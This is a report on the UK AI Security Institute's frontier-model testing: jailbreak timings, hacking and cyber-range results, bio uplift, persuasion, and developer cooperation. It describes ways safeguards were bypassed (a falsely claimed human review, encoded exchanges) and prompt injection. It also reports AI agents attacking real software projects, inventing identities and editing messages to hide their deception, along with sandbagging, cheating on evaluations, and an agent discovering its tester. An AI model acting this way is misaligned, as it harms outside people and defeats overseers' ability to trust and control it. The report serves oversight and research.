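For two years the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, covering two years of tests on more than 30 models. The report doesn't name the models, so readers can see how fast the best scores rose but not which company's model achieved them. Much of the institute's 2026 work does name models, and it has made several of the December figures out of date.

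### The time needed to defeat safeguards

The institute's testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they attacked. They look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that make a model answer many different forbidden requests. For the Trends Report, they compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert used a publicly known weakness to defeat the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes. Defeating the later model's safeguards required a new attack and more than seven hours, and a novice would presumably need far longer.

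That 40-fold rise comes from one pair of models, in one of the subjects that developers defend best. The testers defeated some other recent models with basic, widely available attacks, and often got answers to harmful requests much more easily outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

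Expert hours may also be becoming a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work too, the time a human expert needs no longer indicates what an attack would require.

### Hacking ability over time

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later, the best models averaged 50%, and one had completed expert-level tasks, which normally require at least ten years' experience. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

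The institute also measures progress by a model's time horizon. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). To keep the results comparable, the testers allow every model 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes) per task.

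In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raised the estimated annual growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The institute couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

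The February estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software tasks. The set of tasks is the weak point, because only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The tasks had become too easy to measure the best models, and without the token limit the institute couldn't calculate a horizon for those models at all. It had also timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

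### Attacks on simulated networks

Single tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

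Anthropic then supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished a second range that no model had finished before, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges were easy targets, with no defenders and with weaknesses planted for models to find. The institute spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to learn whether a model could find a way in that nobody had planted.

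On 1 December the institute announced that two models had succeeded in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released about ten weeks earlier. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said staff had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

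The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out two further limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders probably matters more than the head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of the company's short network-attack exercises but in only 52% of those on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

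Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI discussed this argument in a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what the models can do, because customers get them with safeguards and criminals may need time to adapt. But it does suggest that success in such tests doesn't immediately lead to widespread damage.

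### How far behind open-weight models are

The institute measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, because developers can't recall open-weight models after release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the institute published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

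The institute gave two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, then compared their release dates with those of closed models that had similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The institute trusts the range result less because it has only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

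The open models were cheaper too. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026. The institute warned against predicting this, because the closed models had just made an unusually large jump. Its joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor of the American institute, supports the caution. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in July this newer Chinese model still trailed the leading American closed models.

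### Help with chemistry and biology

For its chemistry and biology tests, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on each subject and had people with doctorates answer them for comparison. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts' 38%, or about 61%. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, models scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, or roughly 83%.

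The institute also ran an uplift study, in which people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Some used a frontier model, and the others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio makes the difference sound bigger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply that about 54% of the model group did. The Trends Report gives the ratio but not the two success rates, so the difference between them is unknown.

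Writing a feasible procedure is easier than carrying it out. The institute scored the procedures with a checklist and tried only some of them in a laboratory. It reported that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more succeeded more often, though keener or more able people may have used it more. In 2025, models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but had trouble putting the pieces in the right order.

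By October 2026 the institute was also studying specialised biological models. It found that developers of open-weight protein models can remove dangerous abilities by leaving certain data out of training. The method did not harm the models' other abilities, but a user could undo it with further training.

### Persuasion

In December 2025 *Science* published the institute's experiments on political persuasion, which tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 participants. Participants gave their views on a political issue before and after a conversation with a model, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference than size. With such training, a small open-weight model could rival much larger commercial ones.

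Of the instructions tested, telling the models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence made them most persuasive, but it also made their claims less accurate. This is worrying, though the experiment may overstate the risk because its participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, which voters may not want to do.

The institute's other work suggests that ordinary chatbot use did little harm to voters' knowledge. It surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used AI to research the 2024 general election in the week before polling. In randomised trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot were about as well informed afterwards as those who used a search engine. The two sets of results are compatible because these chatbots were answering questions rather than trying to persuade anyone.

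### Agents that acted beyond their task

The institute made a surprising finding by accident in July 2026, when it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

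In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Agents had been acting this way for three days before a security alert exposed them. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

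No one had told the agents to deceive anybody, but the institute had made such behaviour more likely by giving them open internet access, switching off the developers' filters and setting no rules about what they could do online. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable by the intended route. Agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same, so the faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour.

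Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. These figures are not reliable failure rates, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and working accounts for others attempting the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

The institute disclosed its own mistakes and paused its riskiest cyber tests, so it is hard to believe that this incident was a stunt to advertise the power of new models, a possibility some commentators raised about incidents like this, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute resumed most testing only around the start of October, after adding live monitoring and tighter internet controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic found four other incidents in cyber tests built by an outside partner, who had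 told Claude it was in a sealed simulation and then connected it to the internet by mistake.

The institute then studied the behaviour deliberately. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it put the model through cyber exercises in which another AI model generated everything Astra saw, so that no action could reach the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, it did so in 60 of 499 trials (12%), but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions explicitly forbade using the internet. Such a prohibition only helps if the person giving the task thinks to include it.

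### Which findings needed the developers' permission

The institute needs a developer's permission to test a model before release, or to test any model without its safeguards, even one already on sale.

| Finding | What the institute tested | Could outsiders do it with released models? |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to defeat safeguards | Models with their safeguards on, often in partnership with developers | Mostly, unless developers ban their accounts |
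| Growth in hacking ability | Closed models, some before release | For older models, but newer ones may refuse or block the tasks |
| Zero Energy | OpenAI models with cyber safeguards off | No |
| Lag of open-weight models | Open-weight models and older closed ones | Yes |
| Help with chemistry and biology | Unnamed models, some possibly with altered safeguards | Partly, because public versions refuse some questions |
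| Persuasion | Open-weight and commercial models | Yes |
| Agents acting beyond their task | Closed models with cyber filters off | Not under the same conditions |

If developers stopped cooperating, the institute could still do much of this work, including all of its research on persuasion. It would lose the most alarming results, mainly because it could no longer switch off safeguards. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI released it. It would have learned the same thing a week later if it had started on launch day with the safeguards off, but it might never have learned it with them on. Early access matters more for fixing a problem before customers get the model than for finding it.

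If developers stopped cooperating, the institute could partly compensate by testing open-weight models, because their safeguards are so easy to get round. Based on the July figures, those tests would show roughly what closed models could do in cyber 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute's warnings would therefore come about half a year later, or later still if open models fail to reproduce jumps like Mythos Preview's.

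### What the tests cannot establish

A model that fails a task may only have needed better tools or more time. The institute once spent two weeks improving the software through which a model worked, and the model's score on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute expects to underestimate some models for this reason, and because it often can't fine-tune them.

Successes can also mislead, because an agent that gets the answer by a shortcut may lack the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Staff therefore have to read the records of what an agent did as well as its scores.

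A model that detects that it is being tested could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent in a sealed environment and tried to keep it from finding out where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, identified a member of staff and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

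It is harder to establish whether models sandbag, or do badly on purpose, without being prompted to. For the Trends Report, the institute ran an automated search through more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, though in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The search could only catch a model that wrote down its intention. The institute has also tried to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity. This worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a complex task, and it requires deep access that developers rarely give.

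A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody real can be hurt. The institute still doesn't know how far the agents in the July incident believed that the people they were deceiving were fictional. If they did believe it, the incident exaggerates their willingness to harm real people, although the messages they sent were real. Good results are also hard to interpret. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended the model's system card to warn that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

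## Whether developers act on the findings

The institute's tests and reports have influence only if a developer or ministry acts differently because of them, for example by retraining a filter after reading about a jailbreak. That change makes people safer only if someone who wants help with a weapon then can't get it from that model or any other.

The government mostly measures the institute's output, which is the easiest thing to count. For 2025-26, DSIT credited the institute with testing models, securing access agreements, recruiting staff and publishing a report. It listed this work under the aim "technology you can trust". The only indicator for that aim has little to do with the institute's tests: it is the share of adults who report having recently seen potentially harmful material online, which was 66% in mid-2025, down from 68% a year earlier.

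### Fixes that developers have described

The best evidence of the institute's influence on developers is in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025.

In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI had launched both products, in July and August.

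OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. It responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining the classifiers that look for harmful content. It fixed a set of flaws in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. It also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring.

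Anthropic let British and American government testers attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to catch jailbreaks of Claude. One attack bypassed the classifiers entirely by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched it. A more sophisticated jailbreak encoded the harmful exchange so that the classifiers didn't detect it, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attack. The restructuring is probably the most substantial change any developer has publicly linked to the institute's work, since a patch for one jailbreak can leave similar ones working.

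The credit is hard to divide between the British and American teams, however. Anthropic thanked them together and did not say which team found which flaw. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, attributed both companies' improvements to CAISI's research, done in partnership with the British. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* left the details to the companies. The fastest fix certainly followed an American finding. CAISI discovered how to take over a ChatGPT Agent session, with a success rate of about 50%, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

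In a later case, OpenAI acted on a finding without anyone confirming that the repair worked. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated the model's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the testers couldn't verify the final safeguards. OpenAI released the model anyway on 23 April 2026. It reported that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that other outside testers had found in separate campaigns, but this doesn't show whether the institute's jailbreak would still have worked.

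The institute has also influenced OpenAI by making a mistake. After agents went beyond their task in cyber tests run by the institute and by Irregular, OpenAI (2026) promised in August to review its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how OpenAI assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a test must stop. The review could make tests safer, but could also give OpenAI more say over what the institute may test.

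### The claim of "dozens of vulnerabilities"

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute had identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, citing DSIT's annual report for 2025-26. The passages about the institute in that report's performance chapters give no such number. The phrase appears in *Our 2025 year in review*, a blog post by the institute's director at the time (Beaumont, 2025), who applied it to the tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic.

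Beaumont didn't define a vulnerability or list the ones he had counted. OpenAI's reports would account for a dozen or more, while Anthropic described five types of attack without giving a total. The number depends heavily on what one counts, because one report can cover several flaws and one flaw can allow many jailbreaks. Beaumont also mentioned 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the security company Gray Swan. That is presumably a count of successful attacks, many of which exploited the same weaknesses, so it can't sensibly be added to the dozens.

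Some discoveries also came after release. The work with OpenAI continued through two launches, and Anthropic reported that government testers had found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Ministers have been less careful about the timing. In December 2025 the UK government (2025) announced that the institute was helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were "widely used". Narayan made the same claim in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This is true of some fixes, but no one has published how many.

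The developers made the repairs themselves, and there is little public evidence that they worked. OpenAI reported that the institute repeatedly attacked the company's safeguards as they changed, and concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, according to OpenAI, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and triggered so many warnings that the company would probably have banned a real attacker. This is useful evidence about the system as a whole, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported how each flaw was repaired and retested, and Anthropic published no comparable overall assessment.

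Public databases often record software flaws and the versions that fix them. AISI says that in September 2025 it and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explored how far such practices could suit AI safeguards. Keeping a jailbreak secret is reasonable while it still works, and perhaps for some time afterwards if similar attacks might succeed. But developers could publish how many flaws were reported, fixed and retested without revealing how the attacks worked.

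Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a comparable account of fixes, although the institute has tested its models since 2023. In Beaumont's review, the company appears only as a research partner.

### Whether any developer has delayed a release

There is no public record of a developer stopping or postponing a release on the institute's advice. A developer might have done so privately, but in the clearest known case to the contrary, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the institute could check the repaired safeguards.

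According to Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back for a time because the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a level defined in OpenAI's own safety framework. Before the launch, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a group of testers. In Astra's system card, OpenAI attributed its stricter controls on training and testing to lessons from a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI was therefore following its own rules and responding to its own security incident, though the institute's results may have added to its caution.

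The institute can't order a delay, and ministers have so far only appealed to developers. In October 2026 Narayan told them, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A developer has little reason to resist a patch, which protects its reputation and may take only a few days, but if it postpones a launch it loses sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. Voluntary testing may well therefore produce many repairs and few delays, even when the testers think a delay is necessary.

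### What others would have found anyway

Developers might have made some of the fixes that followed the institute's reports anyway, since they have large security teams and also hire private testers. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing on the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, in three campaigns besides the institute's work. VentureBeat reported that FAR.AI, a private group, found three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in 40 hours.

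Developers also find new kinds of attack without government help. In December 2025 OpenAI updated the security of its Atlas browser after internal testing uncovered a new class of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads (eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025)). By then OpenAI was using automated systems to search continuously for such attacks. It later trained Astra against an automated attacker of this kind. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of prompt injections fell from about 3.8% to 0.2%.

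Still, the institute probably found some flaws that the companies had missed. Anthropic gave the government testers a record of the vulnerabilities it already knew about, so they had little reason to report those again. Anthropic's engineers had designed the classifiers, and the company also uses public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, but it was the government testers' jailbreak that led it to restructure its safeguards. The institute also broke safeguards that OpenAI was about to rely on for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also valued the governments' knowledge of intelligence analysis and of how attackers operate, which private testing firms may find hard to match.

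The institute's deep access makes it harder to judge how much its findings matter. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI pointed out that some of the same failures would be much harder for malicious users to reach without such help. So some of the vulnerabilities OpenAI fixed might never have mattered. But a determined attacker can also spend months on one model, when the institute may have only a week.

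A developer could measure the institute's contribution by logging the flaws its own staff and contractors had found before it read the institute's reports. If the institute reported 20 flaws and 15 were already in the log, it would have contributed five new ones, plus any time saved by finding some of them sooner than the developer would have. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a comparison, so the public evidence supports the claim that the institute helped but is not enough to estimate how much.

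### Weaknesses in the government's own systems

The institute can also influence the government it belongs to, even if developers change nothing. Beaumont wrote that in 2025 it ran exercises and briefings to prepare national security officials and other departments for more capable AI. Outsiders can't tell what the officials did differently afterwards. The effect of the institute's public work is also hard to trace because, as Computer Weekly noted, it presented its Trends Report as evidence for decision-makers and avoided policy recommendations.

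The clearest results come from a pilot described in *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between DSIT and the NCSC. The centre invited teams from across government to weekly sessions where they used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the government's publicly available code. One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in turn, each checking and challenging the previous agent's work, and a person then verified the results. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first, then had a model work out how an attacker might combine the flaws the tools found.

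In a month, the teams from nine organisations produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff costs. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had protected against them. One of the critical flaws was in the code of a key digital service. An outsider could post a specially worded comment on a proposed change to that code to run commands on the machine that processed such changes, and possibly steal passwords or tamper with the service. The departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

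The coordination centre led the pilot, with close help from specialists at the institute and the NCSC. The centre also cited the institute's research showing that many models scan code about equally well if the system around them is well designed, and said the pilot bore this out. The institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* calls the pilot a collaboration and describes a similar two-week exercise on the institute's own cloud systems. No one has published how many of the 407 findings depended on the institute's help. The NCSC might well have done something similar without the institute. In June 2026 the NCSC's director of operations said that frontier models were finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*).

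By October the official total had grown to more than a thousand. The Cabinet Office announced that two pilots had helped to identify and fix that many "potential" vulnerabilities, although the summary at the top of its press release left out "potential". The release linked to only one supporting account, the one with 407 findings. The other 600 or so presumably come from the second pilot, for which it gave no breakdown. "Fix" may also be too strong, because the coordination centre had reported repairing all the critical weaknesses but not all 407 findings, some of which needed no repair.

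The same announcement included plans to consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. The institute and the NCSC were to help work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The institute had disclosed two months earlier that its own agents had acted against real people, and this may well have influenced the plans. As of October, they had not been carried out.

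### Whether anyone is safer

The closest thing to a measure of outcomes is the 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to defeat biological safeguards. If that rise is typical, it should deter some people who would have used the models to cause harm. But AISI's comparison can't separate its influence from the effect of the developers' other work, and no one has shown how many would-be attackers gave up or what they did next.

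Some attackers could switch models. A repair to ChatGPT doesn't protect anyone from an open-weight model with similar abilities and weak safeguards, and in cyber such models are only months behind. A better filter at OpenAI or Anthropic may delay this sort of harm rather than prevent it, though the delay is useful if defenders use the time well. Repairing a flaw in government code has a more lasting effect, because the flaw is gone whichever model an attacker uses.

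## Why developers cooperate, and when they have not

OpenAI and Anthropic fixed flaws that British testers had reported, but the testers had access only because the companies chose to give it. A developer can stop cooperating without penalty. It may cooperate purely out of self-interest, and the government can then rely on its cooperation for as long as that interest lasts.

### What a developer gains

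The institute gives developers expert testing at the British taxpayer's expense, but large developers can buy similar help. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with weaker safeguards, for approved users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, and another contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon.

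States also have secret knowledge of weapons and hostile hackers that contractors can't easily match. An American developer can get much of this from its own government, but Britain may still add something. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

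Cooperation can also improve a developer's reputation. The institute doesn't certify models, but a developer can advertise that the institute tested one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said that the American government, the institute and private testers had attacked the models for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, Quartz reported. The American government nevertheless cut off foreign users within days, over concerns that people could bypass the safeguards.

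The benefit of good relations with ministers is harder to value. The British government buys AI services, approves data centres and writes copyright law, so a developer has reasons to stay on good terms with it even if nobody promises anything in return.

Some people at these companies also believe that their products could cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to want outside testers. But news broke the same week that Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1 from the institute, so such beliefs among staff evidently don't guarantee the institute access.

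Finally, a developer may cooperate because it hopes to avoid a stricter law. Political scientists and regulatory scholars have studied this motive the most.

### The threat of law behind a voluntary scheme

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should usually begin with persuasion, become tougher only if a company resists, and ease off when it complies. They pictured the available measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most cases end, followed by warnings, fines, prosecution and, at the top, loss of the company's licence. They thought persuasion works better when a company knows that refusal could lead to severe measures, but the institute can only persuade.

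A related idea, the "shadow of hierarchy", is that companies regulate themselves because they expect the state to legislate if they don't. It doesn't require a regulator with existing powers. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied it to the European paper and plastics industries in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), and found that the threat of legislation was an important reason companies accepted voluntary environmental commitments.

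This second idea suits Britain better, since Parliament could still create the powers that the institute lacks. But the threat of a law has to be credible, so ministers must seem willing to pass one and it must be able to hurt the developer. The second condition is doubtful for companies with their staff, servers and most of their customers abroad.

### An illustrative sum

This example uses invented numbers to show how a developer might weigh one request for early access, first when ministers might legislate and then after they have ruled out legislation.

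| | A law is possible | Ministers have ruled out a law |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the testers' findings | 4 | 4 |
| Better reputation | 2 | 2 |
| Lower chance of a costly law | 5 | 0 |
| **Total benefit** | **11** | **6** |
| Delay to the release | 7 | 7 |
| Risk of a leak | 1 | 1 |
| **Total cost** | **8** | **8** |
| Decision | Cooperates | Refuses |

The benefit of 5 could come from a law that would cost the developer 50, if cooperating made the law 10 percentage points less likely (0.10 × 50 = 5). The other benefits of cooperating fall short of its costs by 2, so the developer cooperates if doing so reduces the chance of the law by more than 4 percentage points (2 ÷ 50). The threat of a law therefore needn't be very large, but it must depend on how developers behave. If Parliament were certain to pass the law anyway, or ministers had ruled it out, cooperating would not make it less likely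 and this benefit would be zero.

The institute can also change the result without Parliament's help. If faster testing cut the cost of delay from 7 to 4, the total cost would be 5, and the developer would cooperate even with no law in prospect. A tester without powers therefore has a reason to accept short tests, although they miss rare failures.

The example leaves out two complications. First, a law would affect every developer, so each would prefer that its rivals cooperate to prevent one. This may not matter much with only a handful of developers, because ministers would notice a single refusal. The second is more awkward for the theory, because some developers say they want legislation. Anthropic's letter to MPs of 4 December 2026 (White, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) pointed to an essay by Dario Amodei proposing principles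 for AI safety law, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. The threat of a law should have less effect on a company that is asking for one, unless the law it wants differs from the one it would get.

### Most developers held back in early 2024

In late April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley Park summit, *Politico* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their models before release. Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing.

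The companies gave different explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to satisfying testers in every country separately and considered the American institute Meta's main partner. The British could deal with Clark's problem by building better tests and agreeing procedures, but better tests would not remove Clegg's objection.

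The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded on 28 May. It praised the institute's team but expressed "major concern" about access, Research Professional News reported. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, which it considered a breach of the Bletchley agreement. However, the Bletchley statement had not promised access to anyone. The committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) also urged ministers to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

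Sunak had called a general election six days earlier, so the recommendations passed to his successor. The companies suffered some bad publicity but no obvious commercial harm.

Ministers still preferred not to name anyone. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given the institute early access to their latest models. Parallel Parliament records Narayan's reply that the government did not give "a running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities. There are sound reasons for this, since a developer may not want rivals to know that a new model is ready for testing. But it also protects a developer that refuses access, because its reputation won't suffer if nobody hears about the refusal.

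Access improved soon after the 2024 reports. Anthropic let the institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 20 June, and the joint British and American tests followed in the autumn. The theory could explain this, because Labour was far ahead in the polls and its 13 June manifesto promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. But Anthropic had probably arranged the June test before the manifesto appeared, and by then the institute had built much of what Clark thought was missing.

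The following year fits the theory less well. The government kept delaying the promised bill, and in July 2025 ministers were still arguing that existing regulators should deal with most AI. Yet OpenAI was meeting the institute's testers about once a week that summer, probably because their findings had become more valuable. OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT Agent, the first product it treated as highly capable in biology, and it needed to know whether the safeguards would hold. If the value of the findings in the example rises from 4 to 7, the developer cooperates without any threat of law (9 against 8).

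### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. A short one followed 22 days later, and details of the tests for dangerous abilities appeared only on 28 April. Google mentioned outside testers without identifying them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. *Time* magazine, which first reported the letter, also reported that Google had given the model to the institute only after releasing it, which the company had not previously made clear.

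Google said the report was missing because the March release was "experimental". It said it had run its own safety tests and would publish the results when the finished version came out. The parliamentarians replied that the label made no difference if the public could use the model, and Google had offered it to all users of its free service within days. Their objection seems right, because a criminal can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

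It is harder to say whether Google broke the Seoul commitments. Google insisted that it was keeping them and that the institute was among its testers. Both claims could be true, because the companies had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and had set no date for publishing safety results. This vagueness allowed Google to claim compliance even though its release defeated much of the commitments' purpose.

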